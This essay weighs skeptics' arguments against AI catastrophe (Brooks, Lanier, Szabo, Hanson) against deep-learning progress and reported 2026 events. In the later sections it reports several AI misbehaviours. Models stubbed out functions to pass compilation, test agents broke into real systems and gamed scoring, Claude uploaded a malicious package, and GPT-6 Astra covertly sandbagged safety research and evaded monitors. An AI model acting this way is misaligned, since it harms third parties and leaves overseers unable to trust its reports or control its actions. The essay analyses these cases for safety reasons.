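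Allen and Greaves said much less against building AI from scratch. They thought AI research was far from succeeding and subject to the same "complexity brake", but AI Impacts found too little support in their article to judge either claim. Yudkowsky had raised a related objection in a comment on Aaronson's post. Someone who doesn't know how to build AI will find that it feels very hard, and may mistake this feeling for knowledge that AI is far away. He wrote that flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years off, and still looked that way when it was five years off. This is a good objection to confident predictions that AI will come much later, though ignorance is no reason to expect it soon either.

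### Turing's plan for a machine that learns

Turing had already suggested how engineers could build an intelligent machine without understanding it. Turing (1950) guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits could hold its own in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away:

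60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 billion digits

To save time, Turing proposed writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better design. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be quicker, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

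Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behavior to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Today's developers do almost exactly this. They compare designs by trying them, and they train each one with gradient descent. Turing's sixty programmers would have needed nearly 130,000 years to write GPT-3's 175 billion weights, which take up about 2.8 trillion binary digits at 16 per weight. Turing wrongly assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. But he correctly saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach very slowly, because each one carries so little information. Predicting text avoids this problem. When a model chooses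 among 50,000 possible next tokens, the right answer can carry up to about 16 bits of information, compared with one bit for a "yes" or "no".

### Brooks's bet on a missing idea

Brooks considered the question more carefully than most skeptics, because he weighed alternatives to his own explanation of why progress on robots and artificial creatures had stalled, which was that researchers were missing an idea. If the cause was instead wrong settings, simple surroundings or slow computers, AI researchers did not need anyone brilliant, because "time and the natural process of science will see us through". Brooks bet on the missing idea, which meant that researchers would have to wait for "a few Einsteins or Edisons".

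He also described what a missing idea would look like. Suppose programmers simulate falling and colliding objects but leave out mass. The simulated falling works, because gravity accelerates everything equally, and this encourages them. The collisions never work, however much they adjust the program and however fast their computer is. So if an idea is missing, neither tuning nor computing power will help.

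Wrong settings were a larger part of the trouble than Brooks thought. He had suggested using five layers instead of three, but he expected that someone would already have stumbled on such an improvement. Removing any one of the middle layers from the Toronto group's eight-layer network lowered the accuracy of its top prediction by about 2 percentage points.

Researchers in 2002 could not simply have added layers, though. Backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of the units it passes through, and the units in common use had a slope of at most 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, this is the most that could remain of the training signal after passing back through each number of layers:

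- three layers: 0.25³ ≈ 0.016
- five layers: 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001
- eight layers: 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.000015

The lowest layers therefore learned almost nothing. To counter this, the Toronto group used units whose slope is exactly 1 whenever they are active. Very deep networks still did badly. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network of 56 layers made more errors than one of 20, even on the training examples. They fixed this by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, so that the block only had to learn what to change. They then trained a network of 152 layers. These were real ideas, but they concerned the arithmetic of training and required no theory of how people see.

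Brooks was right to doubt that simple surroundings were the whole problem, but they mattered a lot. The Toronto network was in outline a much larger version of LeCun's digit reader, trained on varied photographs instead of ten digits. Later, language models could learn from most of the internet. Photographs and text are not quite surroundings in Brooks's sense, since they don't respond to what the network does, but they required far more of a network than anything he had seen.

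His worst mistake was about computing power. He argued that a shortage of it could hardly be holding researchers back, because it had doubled every eighteen months or two years since the field began. But computing power can double for fifty years and still be far too small. Training the Toronto network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. That is 30 doublings, which would take 60 years at one doubling every two years. It happened in 13 years, largely because companies spent vastly more money.

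Brooks himself had a good counterexample. A chess program from the mid-1960s examined a few hundred positions a second. Deep Blue worked in much the same way but searched hundreds of thousands of times faster, and Kasparov thought it played as though it had a plan. Bob Constable of Cornell University had told Brooks that his theorem-proving programs also seemed more strategic once they could search deeper. Brooks was still right that more computing power would not be enough by itself, because a huge network trained on little data mostly memorizes its examples.

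He bet that the missing idea was a piece of mathematics about living systems, as powerful as the idea of computation and perhaps just as simple. He imagined giving a working computer to a society that had electricity but no computers, and thought its scientists would have to invent the notion of computation before they could understand the machine or build another. He expected that discovering the equivalent for perception would let computers separate objects from their background, read facial expressions and recognize things in general. Deep networks learned to do all three without anyone first discovering that mathematics.

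He had assumed that if the settings were wrong, someone would have found better ones by accident. But depth, data and computing power had to increase together, and the units needed modest changes too. A researcher who changed only one of these in 2002 would have seen little improvement and could easily have concluded that the problem was more fundamental than the settings.

### Abilities nobody designed

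In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in effect ran Brooks's test for a missing idea on language. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss of each. When the amount of computation *C* was used well, the loss followed a simple curve called a scaling law:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Similar curves held for model size and data, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered little. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. If language had required an idea that the design lacked, the curve should have flattened at a loss well above the human level, but it didn't flatten over the range tested.

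Language models gained new abilities as their loss fell, although loss does not measure ability directly. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favorable, although they had not trained it to identify opinions. GPT-3 also learned to add. With some worked examples in the prompt, the full model added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion weights was right only about half the time.

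Researchers disagree about how sudden such improvements are. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 70 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). At 95 percent per digit, it gets 77 percent of whole answers right, so steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump in the score. Their explanation is probably right for arithmetic, and it means better measurements would give more warning. But even if the improvement is gradual, the model learned to add without an engineer writing an addition program.

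Hofstadter changed his mind when he saw what these systems could do. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he traced his old view to the computers of about 1960, which were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. Making such rigid machines behave fluidly had seemed hundreds of years away. Now he thought the human mind might be less complex and mysterious than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and the speed of the change terrified him. He was especially surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. A commenter offered a partial explanation. Signals travel one way while the model produces a token, but it then runs again on that token and everything before it, so its output acts as a kind of loop.

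Hofstadter's change of mind is evidence, though not proof, because he had spent decades thinking about what machines lacked and did not want to give up his belief.

### Improvement by trial and measurement

Deep learning advanced without theorists first explaining intelligence, and engineers often had no correct explanation even of their own techniques. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization, which rescales the numbers passing between layers and makes training much faster. They thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as the earlier layers changed. Three years later Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made the inputs shift again, and the networks trained almost as well as before. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, who had helped design the network behind today's language models, tested several variants of one of its parts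 and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

Scaling laws are measurements too, and the first ones were misleading. Kaplan's results suggested that developers with more computing power should use most of it to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that training data should grow as fast as model size. They then trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-weight model with roughly the same amount of computation. Hoffmann's measurements showed that developers had spent two years building models that were too big for their training data.

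Theory has sometimes helped. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how to choose settings on a small network that would also suit a large one. They used settings found on a model with 40 million weights to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the GPT-3 model of that size. But their theory describes how numbers behave in a large network, not what makes a network intelligent, and it would apply equally well to a network that predicted the weather.

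Developers in 2026 still make much of their progress by experiment. They try a change on small models, measure the loss, project the result to a larger scale and then pay for a full run. OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But developers can't work out from a forecast of the loss which abilities a model will have. People learned that GPT-6 Astra could paint with a robot arm because someone at OpenAI connected it to one. The gains in efficiency that Cotra underestimated also came far more from experiment than from any theory of mind.

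### Were backpropagation and the transformer the missing ideas?

The skeptics may have been right that ideas were missing, and researchers may then have found them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argued that general methods win because they use ever cheaper computing, while building in human knowledge helps only for a time. Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). As *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarizes his case, learning systems succeeded only because people designed them ingeniously, so nobody should describe their success as pure search and learning.

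Brooks had a point, since deep learning did depend on researchers' ideas. LeCun's digit reader and the Toronto network both search for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, a design inspired partly by research on the visual system of cats. Backpropagation was another such idea, and so was the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 and most language models have used since.

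A transformer lets every word in a passage draw information from other words. It computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. To work out how much one word should draw on another, it calculates

score = (query of the first word · key of the second) ÷ √*d*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In "the dog dropped the ball because it was tired", the word "it" should draw heavily on "dog". Nothing in the formula concerns dogs or pronouns, and gradient descent has to find queries and keys that make the right connection.

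There is evidence that the transformer filled a real gap. Kaplan and colleagues also tested an older kind of network, which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a summary forward. It matched transformers on the first words of a passage but stopped improving after about a hundred, while transformers kept improving. Brooks's simulation without mass would suggest this kind of plateau. But the transformer was not the only design that could fill the gap. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao built Mamba, a network based on a different principle, and at about three billion weights it matched transformers twice its size.

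This defense fails because designing a good training procedure is different from understanding what the training produces. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They knew an important procedure, which was to save seed from the best plants. Backpropagation and the transformer are knowledge of the same kind. They specify how to adjust weights and how to pass information between words, but not what the network will learn about grammar, chess or prime numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain that afterwards, and it may matter a great deal for control, but developers did not need to finish it before building the systems.

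The skeptics had asked for much more than a procedure. Horgan wanted to know how brains make minds, and Allen and Greaves wanted a deep science of cognition. AI researchers had known about backpropagation since the 1980s, so it can't be the idea the skeptics were waiting for. The transformer came later, but its inventors were trying to improve machine translation and train faster on parallel processors, and they needed no theory of cognition to do it.

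The distinction between training and understanding also explains why the complexity brake argument failed. Allen, Greaves and Hofstadter were right that intelligent behavior is enormously complicated, but they assumed that a person would have to understand the complications to write them down. In deep learning, training encodes them in billions of weights that nobody writes, and what people have to understand fits in a textbook chapter.

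### The missing ingredient today

Few critics now maintain that engineers must understand the mind first. Critics now usually argue that current systems lack one essential ingredient and that more training of the present kind won't supply it. LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for explicit symbols and rules. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers who built the 2012 network, said in 2025 that models generalize far worse than people do. Sutton argued the same year that learning to imitate text was the wrong foundation, because it gives a system no goals and no experience of the consequences of its actions. Others point to continual learning. A new employee gets better at a job for months, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once developers release it.

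These are serious arguments, and some come from people who built the field. Unlike the older premise, they can also be tested, and Brooks's example suggests a way to do it. If an ingredient is missing, performance on tasks that need it should stay flat through several tenfold increases in computation, then jump when someone changes the design. If performance rises steadily as developers scale up the same design, the ingredient was already there or was never needed. Critics would have to name the tasks in advance, because otherwise they could answer each success by saying that the task didn't need the ingredient.

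François Chollet, then at Google, did name his tasks in advance. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver looks at a few pairs of colored grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. He chose puzzles that memorized knowledge would not solve. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o, released four years later, solved only about 5 percent, though it was much stronger in most other ways. This was good evidence that the models lacked something. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent within the contest's cost limit. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet agreed that o3 was a real advance and more than a larger version of the old models.

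Chollet was right that plain language models lacked something, but researchers supplied it within about five years after he published his puzzles. They did this by changing what they rewarded in training, without a theory of reasoning.

Continual learning should be tested in the same way. Researchers could give models and human beginners an invented job, such as maintaining a large program in a new programming language, and follow both for six months, letting the models keep notes. The models would probably start far ahead, so the important result would be how long each group kept improving. Suppose the models stopped improving after a week while the people went on learning, and larger models stopped at the same point. That would strongly support the critics, unless better note-taking or occasional retraining was enough to close the gap. Artificial Analysis saw gains from models' own notes,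 but over far too short a period to settle this.

It also matters whether a catastrophe requires the ingredient. A system that can't learn a job over several months could still do much of the work of AI research, and might then help people find whatever it lacks.

### Verdicts

The premise that designers must understand intelligence before building it has failed. Allen and Greaves argued that there would be no Singularity by 2045 because the software required a deep science of cognition first. Their forecast may still prove right, but engineers have since built machines that prove theorems, write programs and converse, while neuroscientists are still working out how the brain does these things. The case against worrying about AI catastrophe depended heavily on this premise, which was the main reason to expect centuries of delay.

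The premise still holds in the weaker sense that someone has to know how to train a machine. That gives almost no comfort, since researchers already had much of that knowledge when the skeptics wrote and found the rest within a few years. Brooks was wrong that AI had stalled because some mathematics was missing, but missing mathematics could still be why artificial creatures stop evolving, which nobody has explained.

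Today's systems may lack an essential ingredient. If they do, progress could stall for a while, and anyone planning for AI should allow for that. But nobody can tell in advance how long finding the ingredient would take. In the case Chollet tested, it took about five years.

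## Does unreliable, poorly understood software keep machines harmless?

Lanier also argued that even if somebody did write an intelligent program, it would still depend on ordinary software, which was bad and barely improving. In his 2000 essay, he joked that just as superintelligent robots were about to consume humanity, Windows would crash and save us, leaving the robots to beg people to reboot them. He was serious about the underlying idea, and wrote that the features of computers that drive people crazy "are the best insurance our species has for long term survival".

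Lanier thought software was bad mainly because it is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so one wrong character can stop a million-line program. He repeated the point in *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and added that nothing else made of information had this quality. The programmer Eric Raymond disagreed in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), pointing to fruit flies, in which a tiny mutation in the genes that lay out the body can have drastic effects.

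Brittleness makes old code hard to remove, because changing one part of a program breaks others. As a program grows, more and more of it consists of parts that people wrote years earlier for other purposes. Lanier also thought that the work computers have to do grows faster than their speed. His laptop took an hour to index his files in 1990, but his much faster laptop in 2000 took all night. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a computer 100 times faster can handle a problem only 10 times larger. He predicted "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would spend their time maintaining computers.

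Lanier's mathematics was right, and it applies to language models. A transformer computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-3 could read about 2,000 tokens at once in 2020, and Google's Gemini 1.5 could read a million in 2024, which means roughly 240,000 times as many scores. Developers bought more chips and found more efficient ways to calculate the scores or avoid calculating them. Lanier had allowed for this, since he doubted only that faster chips would be enough without new ideas.

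His insurance works only if old code is nearly impossible to clear away, machines stay unreliable at complicated work, and unreliable machines are harmless.

### Old code and the rewrites of 2026

In the year of Lanier's essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that the browser company Netscape had made the worst strategic mistake a software company can make by rewriting its code from scratch. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls his warning and lists several companies that have recently ignored it.

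The fastest of these rewrites was of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to do this or did it twice, so Bun leaked memory and crashed. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move the whole program to Rust in 11 days in May.

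Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing copies saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. As many as 64 copies worked at once. None of the code ran at first, and at one point it had about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies fixed these, then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until every test passed. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

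The new version fixed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known new ones, which the team has since corrected. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so an outside check is useful. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which convinced him that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Contrary to Lanier, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not (quoted in Willison, 2026).

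GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust more cautiously, replacing one component at a time while it continued to release new versions. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separate changes, with people reviewing the work. Engineer's Codex reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, led most of it with support from a team. He estimated that it took around $120,000 and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

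Still, Lanier would have recognized much of what went wrong. Most of Bun's new bugs came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. For example, one line added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. Rust leaves such checks out of finished programs, so Bun stopped adding the file and a feature broke. Lanier had also suspected that the bad habits of human programmers might appear "even if non-human agents were writing the code". When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

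The rewrites also had an unusual advantage, because the old program served as an exact specification for the new one. Sumner kept Bun's design, along with at least one old error. Bun was only five years old and had excellent tests. Many older systems don't, and in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) warns that their code no longer fully describes how they work, because other teams have come to rely on undocumented behavior. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. He calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of many millions of lines in months. Sumner's project exceeded the advertised rate, but rewriting a 1970s pension system whose programmers have retired would be a better test of Lanier's claim.

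### Twenty-seven hours, half the time

Lanier complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". Neural networks are statistical, and they can tolerate imprecision. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, and the model usually gets only slightly worse, whereas rounding off the instructions of an ordinary program would ruin it. But networks can also have their own kinds of failure. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

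A better measure of reliability is how long a job a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

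The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The following January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discussed a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Lanier had called it "essentially impossible" to get computers to do specific, complex tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches, in a way that people could later modify. Models now do many tasks that he would surely have counted as complex.

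But a 50 percent standard leaves him plenty of room, because nobody would hire an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. In METR's 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50 percent but only about 15 minutes at 80 percent, which implies that *b* is close to 1. If the curve has the same shape for a model with a 27-hour horizon, higher standards look like this:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
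|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 7 hours |
| 99% | about 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | under 2 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve far beyond what the tests can confirm, but they show how much the standard matters and how soon Lanier's point could stop holding. Going from 16 minutes to 27 hours is a 99-fold increase, or between six and seven doublings, which would take about two years at the current pace.

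Retrying helps when failures are easy to detect. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone has to recognize the good attempt, which is hard with a research plan, though easy with a test suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

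### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that the agents could pursue goals together that none could have achieved alone.

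In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

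These systems were unreliable in Lanier's sense, and their unreliability did more to cause the harm than to limit it. The simulation leaked because of an ordinary configuration error, and the models misjudged where they were. The software meant to contain a machine can be just as faulty as the machine's own software, whose failures Lanier imagined would stop it. Brittle code also helps intruders, since most break-ins start with a bug in the target's software.

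He treats unreliability as a failure to finish the job. But a system can also finish the wrong job, or do the right one in the wrong place, and then being better at finishing makes things worse. Older machines could also do harm by malfunctioning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report an attack. If he had trusted the system, the false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

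The closest event so far to the Windows crash Lanier imagined came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage supports his argument in one respect, because technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, as the robots in his scenario begged people to do. But it also grounded airliners and delayed operations in hospitals, and a similar crash during an AI emergency could disable the computers of the people trying to respond.

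Unreliability offers some protection against plans that take months and collapse if anyone notices a single mistake. It offers much less against attacks that a machine can easily repeat. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a failure by one of 700 agents does not stop the rest. The 2026 incidents did far less damage than a catastrophe would, but that may be due more to the agents' narrow aims than to their mistakes.

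### What developers can explain about their models

Lanier disliked that AI researchers had stopped caring how their programs worked. Many now care a great deal, but their explanations are still fragmentary. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was plausible but didn't match what had happened inside the network.

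Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and had more success with methods that translate a network's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic uses monitors based on these methods in its products, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

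A month earlier, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. The drop went along with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly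 failed to detect the underperformance.

### Can people use what they can't explain?

Skeptics once found it reassuring that developers understood their software poorly. Developers have since built very capable systems that they still understand poorly, so this is no longer reassuring. Nobody can inspect a new model's weights and confirm how it will behave in an untested situation.

This is alarming only if safety requires understanding, and people safely use many things they can't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out how it relieves pain only in 1971. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still argue about how they cause unconsciousness. Employers can't read an accountant's mind, so they rely on audits, second signatures and limits on who can move money. Developers can similarly restrict what a model can access, record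 what it does and require a person to approve anything serious. OpenAI's discovery supports this reply, since researchers found the problem by carefully comparing behavior, before anyone knew its mechanism.

Testing works best against common failures. If a model passes all of *n* tests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests, all representative of real use. At a billion requests a day, a model that fails once in a million requests would still fail a thousand times a day. That may be acceptable if each failure is just a wrong answer, but not if any of them could be an irreversible disaster.

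Tests of language models are also less trustworthy than drug trials, because a model's behavior can change with how its task is described, while aspirin works the same way whatever the label says. GPT-6 Astra performed differently depending on how the testers described the work, and Anthropic's models took actions in the real world that they treated as simulated. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas aspirin hasn't changed since 1899, so confidence built up over a year may apply to a model that has already been replaced. Comparing models to employees has a similar weakness, because managers have thousands of years of experience with people, and one accountant can't become 700 accountants working together overnight.

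People can use a system safely without understanding it, but the less they understand it, the more they have to rely on limiting what it can do. Nobody needs a theory of neural networks to safely use a model that drafts letters for a person to check. Understanding matters much more when a model runs for days with broad access and little supervision, and companies increasingly want to use models that way.

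### What is left of the insurance

Lanier's claim that old code is nearly impossible to clear away held in a weaker form. He was wrong about well-tested programs, which AI agents can now translate into another programming language in days or months. Old systems with missing tests and undocumented behavior are still hard to replace. That may slow adoption of AI by banks and governments, but it does not stop AI companies from building more capable models.

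The claim that software can't do complex work reliably also held in a weaker form. Models now complete tasks that would take a skilled person several days, but only about half the time, and they do worse when answers are hard to check. This unreliability gives some protection against plans that need long stretches of faultless work, but it is shrinking quickly.

The claim that unreliability keeps machines harmless failed. AI agents that made serious errors of judgment still broke into real companies' systems, although in Anthropic's cases a mistake in the test setup helped them. Nobody has seen whether unreliability would prevent much larger harm, but that is a poor reason to rely on it for protection. Bad software protects people only if it fails safely, so Lanier's reassurance depended entirely on this claim.

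No one knows yet whether advanced AI can be safe if nobody understands it. Tests and restrictions have made many poorly understood technologies safe enough to use, but none of those technologies could act on its own or change its behavior because it was being tested.

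## Are narrow systems cheaper and better than general ones?

Lanier thought bad software would keep an intelligent machine from working properly. Szabo thought that even a working general machine would fail in the market, because cheaper and better narrow programs would already be doing each of its jobs. In 2011 he pointed out that people had been putting bits of human intelligence into machines for centuries, starting with arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting. Each of these abilities had grown explosively for a while, but he saw no such growth in intelligence as a whole, and he doubted that even people had truly general intelligence.

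This argument can reassure people who expect AI to advance quickly. A narrow system is built for one kind of task, while a general system handles many kinds with the same trained model. If narrow systems are always cheaper and better, companies have no reason to pay for general ones. And a program that only does accounts can't take control of anything, however good it is.

### Pin makers and search problems

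Szabo relied partly on Adam Smith, who in 1776 described a workshop where ten people divided pin making into separate steps and made 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought none of them could have made even twenty a day alone. Szabo expected software to specialize much further than people do.

He also argued from computer science that a learner with no assumptions about the world has to consider every possible pattern, and that the number of patterns grows exponentially. For a problem with 100 yes-or-no unknowns, trying every combination takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. If the programmer knows that the problem splits into ten independent parts with ten unknowns each, the program needs at most 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 attempts. A specialized program is fast because someone has built in knowledge like this.

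Szabo wrote in a 2012 LessWrong discussion, *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, that specialized algorithms are "generally far superior to general ones" and that their good and bad effects arrive a little at a time. People could therefore study real problems, such as computer security, and solve them one by one. He predicted that the first general AI would be far worse than existing programs at any particular task. By then, he thought, computers would have taken nearly every job except those where customers want to deal with a person.

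That prediction got the order wrong. General language models arrived while people still did most jobs, and these models were better than any earlier program at many tasks, such as summarizing a contract or explaining an error message. One of Szabo's critics in the LessWrong discussion had suggested that this might happen because specialized algorithms are hard to invent, so for many jobs nobody has one, and a general system only has to compete with a person.

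The argument about exponential search was correct for systems that assume nothing, but it didn't apply to language models. They learn the patterns in what people write, which are a tiny fraction of all possible patterns but general enough for most office work. Szabo had thought a computer could get almost no meaning from a store of knowledge like Wikipedia. If he had been right, specialized programs would have had much less competition.

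### Cyc and the value of knowing a lot

Hanson's case against a single all-purpose design came from the history of AI. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb and helped him win a national tournament of a spaceship battle game. Lenat concluded that researchers overrated clever designs, and that programs learned slowly because they started with so little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense by hand as statements in logic. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading and asking questions.

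Hanson defended Lenat's Cyc project in December 2008. He found Lenat's theory plausible, admired the size and range of Cyc's collection of knowledge, and expected any serious AI project to want to import it. Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating whether a single insight could put one machine far ahead of everyone else. It couldn't if ability comes from a huge stock of knowledge that many people spend years building.

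He also expected machines that could use Cyc to be feasible well before machines that could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million statements and had taken more than a thousand person-years to build. If each statement is equivalent to a 20-word sentence, Cyc held about half a billion words. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, which nobody had to translate into logic.

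Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. Kaplan's finding that a network's shape hardly affects its loss, while more data lowers it, fits Lenat's view better than the idea that everything depends on a brilliant design. But this doesn't favor narrow systems. When people write knowledge down by hand, each new subject takes about as much work as the last, but a network trained on text from every subject can use what it learns from one in another. For example, a network that has learned English grammar from novels doesn't need to learn it again from medical journals.

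### Drexler's AI services

Drexler, who had argued with Vinge about confining superhuman machines, made the most careful case for specialization. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which companies sell AI services, such as translation or engineering design, and the service of developing new ones. Together these services could do anything a general machine could. AI research would speed up as tools automated more of it, but no single machine would have to rewrite itself or pursue goals of its own. Separate services could check each other's work, for instance by competing to find flaws in a plan.

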